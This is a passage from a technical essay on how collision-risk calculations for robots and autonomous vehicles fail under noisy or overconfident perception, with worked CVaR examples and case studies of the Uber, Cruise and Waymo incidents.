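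The computed risk also depends on what the robot assumed before it measured anything. The standard calculation treats all positions as equally likely beforehand, which suits open space better than a pavement. Suppose a robot drives down the middle of a pavement 2 m wide and knows only that a person is somewhere across its width. There is a 50% chance that the person's centre is within half a metre of the robot's line. If the planner took the pavement's edges into account, sensor noise would not dilute the risk below 50%. Even for satellites, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up computed probabilities may not give the long-run collision frequency, because the calculation contains a questionable hidden assumption.

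Hejduk and colleagues give a more practical reply. They separate low collision probabilities based on good data, which mean "safe", from those diluted by uncertain data, which mean "no conclusion", and recommend against manoeuvring in either case. Manoeuvres have their own risks, such as stuck thrusters. Operators also already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which makes up about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite, and an ambiguous encounter adds little to that risk.

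That argument applies poorly to a delivery robot. Stopping usually delays it by a few seconds, and most of the people it might hit are visible from close up, so "no conclusion" is a good reason to slow down.

A third reply replaces probability with confidence. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) defines the confidence in a collision as how often satellites only just on a collision course would appear at least as far apart as the measured distance. In the paper's example, with a combined radius of 2, noise of 2.5 and a measured distance of 5, the Bayesian collision probability is 5%, while the confidence in a collision is 22%. If the measured positions coincide, the confidence is 100% at every noise level.

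Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites with a true distance of 1.99, just close enough to collide. As the noise grew, the Bayesian method more often gave the satellites a probability above 95% of being safe. With their own method, this error occurred in only 5% of cases at every noise level.

The 22% is a confidence, not the share of such encounters that end in a collision, so a planner can't use it as the probability in an expected cost or a CVaR. Lee and Lee (2025) stress this distinction in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*. Martin and colleagues object that confidence distributions still give false confidence in some statements. Lee and Lee consider this worry somewhat exaggerated, because their method protects against false confidence in the statement that matters for a collision.

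Martin would go further and drop the rule that belief in a statement and belief in its opposite sum to one. A robot with a poor sensor could then report little support for either a collision or safety. Its designer would still have to decide what the robot does in that case.

### A robot heading straight at a person

The same calculation applies to a robot on the ground. Suppose a robot and a person have a combined radius of 0.5 m, and the planner checks the moment when their estimated positions coincide. If the position error is 0.1 m in each direction, the collision probability at that moment is almost 1. With errors of 0.5, 2 and 5 m, it falls to 0.39, 0.031 and 0.005.

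CVaR doesn't prevent this. For a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with collision probability p, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula becomes

CVaR = min over c between 0 and 1 of { c + p × (1 − c) / α }

The expression is a straight line in c, so its minimum is at one end. At c = 0 it equals p/α, and at c = 1 it equals 1. The CVaR is therefore the smaller of 1 and p/α. At α = 0.05, the CVaR stays at 1 until the position error reaches about 1.6 m and then falls. With a smaller tail fraction, the CVaR still falls, but it starts to at a larger error, 3.5 m at α = 0.01.

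The next table compares this cost with two others, all at α = 0.05. The values are calculated by assuming normally distributed errors, not measured in an experiment. The cost in the third column is the negative of signed clearance. For the last column, the planner draws a straight line along one side of the person, 0.5 m from the person's centre, and the cost is how far the robot is past that line.

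| Position error | CVaR of collision flag | CVaR of negative clearance | CVaR of distance over a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 | 0.48 m | 0.71 m |
| 0.5 m | 1 | 0.39 m | 1.53 m |
| 2 m | 0.62 | 0.08 m | 4.63 m |
| 5 m | 0.10 | −0.56 m | 10.8 m |

The first two costs fall as the noise grows, and the third rises. The distance between two centres can't be negative, so if the estimated distance is zero, noise can only move the person further away. The distance past a line can change in either direction. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 m, so its CVaR is 0.5 m plus 2.063 standard deviations. Switching from a collision flag to a graded cost is not enough to stop noise from lowering the computed risk, because the shape of the boundary also matters.

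Dilution also affects limits on the collision probability. With a 5% limit, the robot must keep its centre 1.14 m from the person's estimated centre when the error is 0.5 m, and 1.35 m when the error is 1 m. The required distance drops to 0.60 m when the error is 1.5 m, and for errors above about 1.6 m the limit allows the robot to drive straight at the estimate. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) illustrates only the range where the distance grows with the error. In its example, a tenfold increase in the variance of an obstacle's position doubles the distance at which the planner reacts, from 0.86 m to 1.72 m.

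Checking the risk at single moments makes dilution worse than checking it over the whole pass. If the person stands still and the robot drives past in a straight line, only the sideways error affects whether they collide during the pass. The probability of a collision is 0.68, 0.20 and 0.08 for errors of 0.5, 2 and 5 m. These probabilities are still far too low for a robot heading straight at someone, but at α = 0.05 the CVaR of the collision flag would be 1 in every case.

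### Too much uncertainty in a simulated crowd

A robot's designer can cause dilution by overstating the noise as a precaution, whereas the noise satellite operators face is real. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested this by deliberately understating or overstating the uncertainty about a simulated robot's position and about pedestrians' future positions. The robot drove 36 m along a corridor among the pedestrians. The table shows the results for the densest crowd.

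| Robot's position uncertainty | Pedestrian uncertainty | Reached the goal | Average computed risk | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| understated | overstated | 95.4% | 1.59% | 0.72 m/s |
| overstated | overstated | 67.3% | 0.76% | 0.80 m/s |
| understated | understated | 87.7% | 0.09% | 0.80 m/s |
| overstated | understated | 47.3% | 0.04% | 0.80 m/s |

When both uncertainties were too large, the computed risk was less than half what it was when only the pedestrians' uncertainty was too large, and the robot drove faster and failed more often. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to dilution and conclude that designers can't make a robot safe just by inflating its uncertainty.

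The pattern fits dilution, but other causes may have contributed. Overstating the robot's position uncertainty also cut the success rate by 40 percentage points when the pedestrian uncertainty was too small. The team varied the robot's position uncertainty by changing the noise settings of its position-estimation software, which may have made the estimates themselves worse. In the sparsest crowd, overstating both uncertainties barely changed the success rate (98.0% against 99.1%) and reduced the time spent too close to people. The strictness of the planner's risk limit is also unclear, because one equation in the paper limits the collision probability to 5%, while another rejects a movement only above 95%.

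### Overlap tests

Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and move a satellite if the two ellipsoids overlap, instead of comparing a collision probability with a threshold. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations from the estimate doesn't contain the true position about 0.11% of the time. If the ellipsoids (enlarged for the satellites' size) don't overlap, a collision is possible only if at least one doesn't contain its satellite's true position. Satellites on a collision course therefore pass the test at most 0.227% of the time, however noisy the data are.

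The robot version enlarges each obstacle by the region that contains its true position with a chosen probability. *Planning Oriented Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) uses ellipsoids for normally distributed errors and shows that staying clear of the enlarged obstacle satisfies a chance constraint. Like the conformal margins described earlier, this protects people only if the region contains the true position as often as stated.

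The drawback is many false alarms. Hejduk and colleagues applied several rules to about 11,000 past encounters involving 12 NASA satellites. Among those with diluted probabilities, the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have required 33 manoeuvres one day before the encounter, while a 95% overlap test would have required 335. A compromise, which shrinks the uncertainty until the collision probability reaches its maximum, would have required 75. This compromise assumes that new data will not change the measured positions, but in practice it usually does.

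A 95% region requires a distance of 1.7 m between the robot and the person when the position error is 0.5 m, and 12.7 m when it is 5 m. A robot that kept 12.7 m from everyone would never cross a busy square. One commenter on the forum post argues that poor data makes such margins necessary: a system that measures positions to within 100 m can't reliably prevent approaches within 10 m, so it has to avoid approaches within about 100 m, even though most of its manoeuvres will be unnecessary.

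### Costs that grow with ignorance

A designer who wants to keep a risk measure can choose a cost that rises with the position error, such as the distance past a straight line. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses a similar line for robots near people. The line lies between the robot and the person's predicted position, just touching the collision disc, and everything on the robot's side counts as a collision, which gives an upper bound on the collision probability. If a person's estimated position is 3 m away, with an error of 5 m, the computed probability is 0.4% with the disc and 31% with the line.

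The line exaggerates the danger because it also counts people far behind the robot or well off to the side. So it is more useful as a sign that the robot has too little information than as an estimate of harm. EVORA's penalty for unfamiliar terrain follows the same principle.

A penalty for uncertainty should grow with epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) but not with aleatoric uncertainty (actual randomness). If two satellites fired their thrusters at random, their possible paths would spread out and a head-on collision would become less likely, but measurement noise changes only what the operators know about the paths. A planner that merges a pedestrian's unpredictable walking and the detector's error into one distribution can no longer tell these two kinds of uncertainty apart.

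### Slowing down to look again

Suppose the collision probability is 0.5% because the position error is 5 m, and slowing down would let the robot see the person in time to stop. Slowing down is worth the delay if a collision is more than 200 times as bad as the delay. Hitting a person is far worse than that, so even a robot that minimises expected loss should slow down. Bayesians and critics of Bayesian methods can agree on this decision if the planner's options include slowing down to look again. A planner that compares only fixed paths will compute a low risk straight ahead and little benefit from turning. At an error of 5 m, shifting the path 2 m to one side reduces the CVaR of the collision flag only from 0.10 to 0.09.

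The robot has to slow down before it knows whether there is a problem. Suppose its sensor locates people precisely only within 3 m, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². If the combined radius of the robot and a person is 0.5 m, the robot has 2.5 m to stop, so its maximum safe speed is just under 2 m/s. If fog reduces the precise range to 1 m, the limit falls to about 0.7 m/s.

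## Hazards that the risk calculation misses

Slowing down to look again works only if the robot can tell that its information is poor. Some perception errors instead leave the robot confident in a wrong belief, and the risk measure then gives a low risk value.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose the delivery robot's software is overconfident about the dark patch. It reports a drop with probability 0.001 and debris with probability 0.019, when the correct figures are 0.02 and 0.07. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of driving on is

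(0.001 × 200 + 0.019 × 10) / 0.1 = 3.9

The detour costs 5, more than the computed CVaR of 3.9, so the robot drives on. With the correct probabilities, the CVaR would be 47. The computed value is lower than even the true average cost of 4.7, because the software understates the chance of a drop by a factor of 20 and CVaR at this α makes up for a factor of only ten.

A smaller tail fraction would help in this case, because the robot takes the detour at any α below 0.078. But if the software reported probabilities a tenth as large, α would have to be below 0.0078. At that setting, a robot with accurate perception would avoid every patch with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a drop, which at the margin means making about 5,000 detours to prevent one fall.

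The risk calculation cannot account for a hazard that the robot's belief leaves out, whatever tail fraction it uses. Prediction and detection can both leave hazards out. Han and Zhu draw all their simulated futures from a short list of ways an obstacle might move, which they state is not a complete model of how people behave. If a pedestrian is about to turn back for a dropped glove, none of the simulated futures includes the turn, so it does not affect the calculated risk.

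The error from omitting an event depends on α. If the missing event has a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 200, and every other outcome has zero loss, the computed CVaR is too low by 2 at α = 0.1 and by 20 at the more cautious setting of α = 0.01.

### Ten pictures of the same mistake

Suppose a robot takes ten pictures as it approaches a drop-off, and its detector misses the drop-off in 10% of pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If whatever hides the drop-off in one picture also hides it in the others, the chance is one in ten.

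Even a little dependence between misses makes the lower figure far too low. Suppose the detector never recognises 1% of drops, such as a hatch with a painted cover lying half across it. For the other 99%, misses are independent and slightly rarer, so the overall miss rate is still 10% per picture. The chance of missing a drop in all ten pictures is then about 1 in 100, which is 100 million times the figure for independent misses. A test that counts missed pictures would give the same 10% miss rate whether or not the misses were independent.

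A robot that uses Bayes' rule and wrongly treats its pictures as independent becomes overconfident. Suppose it starts with a 0.1 probability of a drop and 0.9 of a shadow, and its detector never reports a drop when there is only a shadow. After ten pictures without a detection, the robot lowers the probability of a drop to about 1 in 90 billion, and the CVaR of driving on is practically zero. If the pictures all share the same error, they provide only as much evidence as one picture. The probability of a drop is then 0.011, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 22.

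To measure the dependence, a tester has to record whole approaches and count how often the detector misses the drop for the entire approach. A set of 300 pictures, ten of each of 30 drops, is a sample of only 30 drops.

### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate interference

Designers measure calibration on familiar scenes, but the experiments described earlier showed that it gets worse when sensor data is corrupted or the surroundings change. For example, when Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the trees and the light, the miss rate of their maps roughly doubled.

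An average miss rate can hide a complete failure on one type of object. If a city introduces a new kind of barrier that a detector never recognises, and these barriers are 1% of all objects, the overall miss rate rises by at most one percentage point. CVaR at α = 0.1 allows for probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to ten, but the software assigns the hazard from these barriers a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by ten.

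Deliberate interference with sensors can hide real objects, shift their apparent positions or create false ones. Unlike noise, it happens when an attacker chooses. An error that noise causes once in a million trips takes up almost none of the tail, but an attacker who can cause the same error at will may do so on every attempt. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to the probability of the error.

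Interference can also last for many frames, as in the simulated lidar attacks described earlier, so it can defeat a robot that relies on repeated looks. A robot that brakes hard for every weak signal is also vulnerable, because anyone who can create a false object can stop it.

### Changing labels in Tempe

Official accident reports show how these failures combine. Nothing in the reports suggests that the cars used CVaR, so the accidents don't test it, but they show what information a tail measure would have needed.

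In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept detecting her but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

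| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
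| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

A planner that kept all these labels and their probabilities would have had the same problem, because none of them came with a path across the road. At 3.9 seconds, the CVaR of a collision would have been zero at every tail fraction. The missing information was her sideways movement, which a record of her earlier positions would have shown.

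The car was then about 74 m from the point of impact. By the braking formula of Kaul and colleagues, it needed to decelerate at about 3 m/s² to stop in time, less than half of the 7 m/s² that the software was allowed to use. Suppose a planner had assigned a 1% probability to her continuing across, and that killing someone is at least 10,000 times as bad as braking gently. The average cost of carrying on would then have been at least 100 times the cost of braking, so even a robot that minimised average cost would have braked.

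The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It began to slow gradually, because it was not designed to use maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

That rule has the same effect as assigning every collision a cost of 1, because hard braking then has no benefit if a collision is certain either way. If the cost had risen with impact speed, braking would have been worthwhile. An immediate deceleration of 7 m/s² at 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, but the software could not brake that suddenly because it limited how quickly braking could build up.

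The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can't prevent a collision.

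### A misread collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 6 m with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering company Exponent.

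The robotaxi had started tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. At 4.8 seconds before impact, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. It dropped her track 2 seconds before impact and recognised her only intermittently afterwards.

Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees, arguing that a pedestrian stuck in a traffic lane, a car heading for her and the first impact were all warning signs. He notes that Exponent itself listed the lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. Even without foresight, braking when the pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second after she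 entered the lane.

The vehicle made its worst decision after the impact. Much of the pedestrian's body was outside the lidar's view, and the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. The software was designed to pull the vehicle over after a side collision, so the vehicle started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

Suppose a car can pull over or stay put after a side collision. Pulling over has a loss of 1,000 if someone is under the car and 0 otherwise, while staying put has a loss of 5 because the car blocks traffic. If p is the probability that someone is under the car, the CVaR of pulling over at α = 0.1 is 10,000p, so the car should stay put if p is above 1 in 2,000. If it minimised average loss, it would stay put only if p were above 1 in 200.

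The robotaxi had ample evidence to put the probability above either threshold. It had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. But a tail measure could have used this evidence only if the robotaxi's belief had included a person it was no longer tracking. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the system had worked as built.

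Two simpler mechanisms did help. The robotaxi braked because it detected occupied space ahead, even though it could no longer reliably label what was there. Later, a monitor detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. Without that monitor, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

### Waymo's closed lanes and its crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis entered freeway construction zones several times in 2026. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

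The incidents came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Measuring how strongly the errors depended on one another would require knowing how many cars handled the same closures correctly. But clusters are expected when cars that share software encounter the same unusual scene.

According to the recall report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If a car doesn't recognise the zone, its risk calculation leaves out a possible outcome. Putting too much weight on other hazards can lead to a bad decision even when perception is correct.

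Suppose a car is 90% sure that the lane beyond some cones is closed. Staying in its own lane, where there is another hazard, has a CVaR of 20. If the designer has assigned a cost of only 10 to entering a closed lane, the CVaR of entering can't exceed 10 at any tail fraction, so the car drives between the cones. To keep the car out, a tail measure would have needed a realistic cost for driving at speed among road workers.

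An earlier recall also concerned the response to a hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping.

Waymo updated the construction-zone software in June and resumed freeway rides on 25 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101, an incident that *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) cites. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and it still had no permanent fix by the end of the month.

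Waymo's crash record is nevertheless much better than human drivers'. Over about 271 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than an average human driver would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The first figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, or about three instead of about 58. These counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

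Independent figures are consistent with this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

The construction-zone incidents do not contradict this record. They caused no collisions, so they don't appear in crash counts, and Waymo describes its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, not freeways. Rare hazards can also go undetected in very large datasets. If a hazard causes a crash once in 100 million miles on average, it still has a 7% chance of causing none in 271 million miles.

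### Detectors for unfamiliar input

One defence is a monitor that compares each scene with the training data and raises an alarm if the scene looks unfamiliar. The planner can then slow down, widen its margins or request help, even if the robot cannot identify what is unfamiliar.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. A robot that checks a new scene every ten seconds would slow down about every 15 minutes. Designers may then be tempted to delay the response, as Uber did in Tempe. A mild response, such as easing off the throttle, makes frequent false alarms easier to tolerate.

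Evidence for these monitors is mixed. When Beemelmanns and colleagues took into account how familiar an object looked, calibration on corrupted data barely improved. Cruise's occupied-space check was useful because it needed no label, but it triggered only a quarter of a second before impact. The robotaxi had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit the pedestrian.

Waymo's June update made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone. This was a sensible use of a weak signal, but the incidents in October and November show that it did not solve the problem.

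### Independent sensors and separate checks

Two sensors that each miss 10% of obstacles will both miss 1% if their errors are independent. But if fog blinds both sensors in 5% of cases and their remaining misses are independent, both miss the obstacle in 5.3% of cases, even though each sensor's miss rate is still 10%. Braking whenever either sensor reports an obstacle also produces nearly twice as many false alarms as using one sensor, if the two sensors' false alarms are independent.

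More sensors don't help if their data pass through the same faulty step. Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, but their data all went to the same prediction software, which discarded the object's history. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off during automated driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber made both systems available again after the crash.

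A separate check on the chosen movement, such as Han and Zhu's final safety filter, can also catch planning errors. Besides the collisions described earlier, the planner that relied on CVaR alone ran out of time in 35% of the bottleneck runs, while the full planner never did. The full planner took 0.54 seconds per decision, compared with 0.41 seconds for CVaR alone, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel about half a metre before it could respond to something new. The filter also uses the same range scan as the planner, so if the lidar misses a glass door, both are likely to miss it.

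### Fallback manoeuvres

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot needs a safer action to fall back on. Engineers of self-driving cars call the goal of this fallback a minimal risk condition, which in practice means a stable stop. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over.

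The planner should therefore compare the risk of a fallback with the risk of staying put, as it would for any other action. Koopman would have required at least a remote operator's approval before the car moved again after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have briefly blocked a lane. On a freeway, the same wait could be much more dangerous.

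A company can also avoid situations that its cars don't handle well. Before it had a permanent fix for flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that after the November incidents the company paused freeway rides in every market where it offered them, although California's order covered only that state. Avoiding such situations is the most dependable fallback because it doesn't rely on a car recognising the danger in time, but passengers lose the service even when the road is clear.

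### Leaving room for the unknown

A designer can also reserve some probability for an unknown hazard and assign that hazard a high cost. For the dark patch, suppose the overconfident robot reserves 0.01 for an unknown hazard with a cost of 200 and scales down its other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1. At α = 0.1, this raises the CVaR of driving on from 3.9 to 23.9.

That would be enough to send the robot on the detour if only the patch could have unknown hazards. But the detour can have them too, and the same reserve raises its CVaR from 5 to 24.5, so the robot still drives over the patch. Using the same reserve for every action raises the calculated risk of each one and leaves their order almost unchanged.

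The reserve therefore has to depend on how well the robot can see. If the detour is over clearly visible pavement and gets a reserve of only 0.001, its CVaR is about 7, and the robot takes it. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes could set the reserve, but a monitor that misses the hazard would also make the reserve too small.

Test data can help set a minimum reserve. If 299 randomly chosen scenes contain no unlisted hazard, the earlier formula for test runs gives 95% confidence that such hazards occur in at most 1% of scenes. This limit applies only to places like those tested. It does not measure how much damage an unlisted hazard would do, so the designer still has to choose a value for that damage. None of the three companies' accident or recall reports describes such a reserve, and the case for it rests on calculations like these.

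A reserve that is too large can freeze the robot. If both the reserve and α are 0.01, the unknown hazard fills the entire tail. Every action with that reserve then has a CVaR of 200, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them. This includes standing still if the designer gives it the same reserve.
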